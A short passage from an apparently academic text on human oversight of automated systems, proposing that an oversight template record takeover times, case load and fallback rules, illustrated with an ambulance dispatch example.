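Gaube and colleagues note that the delay between the first sign of trouble and the failure limits what people can do, and they list available time among the organisational conditions for oversight. Their template covers how often monitoring and intervention take place, but not how long a person needs to take over, how many cases may arrive at once, or what the system does if nobody answers.

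An organisation could add those entries itself. For the minor injury in the previous section, it might record that the dispatcher has 180 seconds, needs 50 when no other case is waiting, and can finish at most four cases if several arrive together. It might also record that the closest-ambulance rule acts after 165 seconds without a response, which leaves 10 seconds to reach the crew and 5 in reserve. An auditor could then compare each figure with the logs and drill results.
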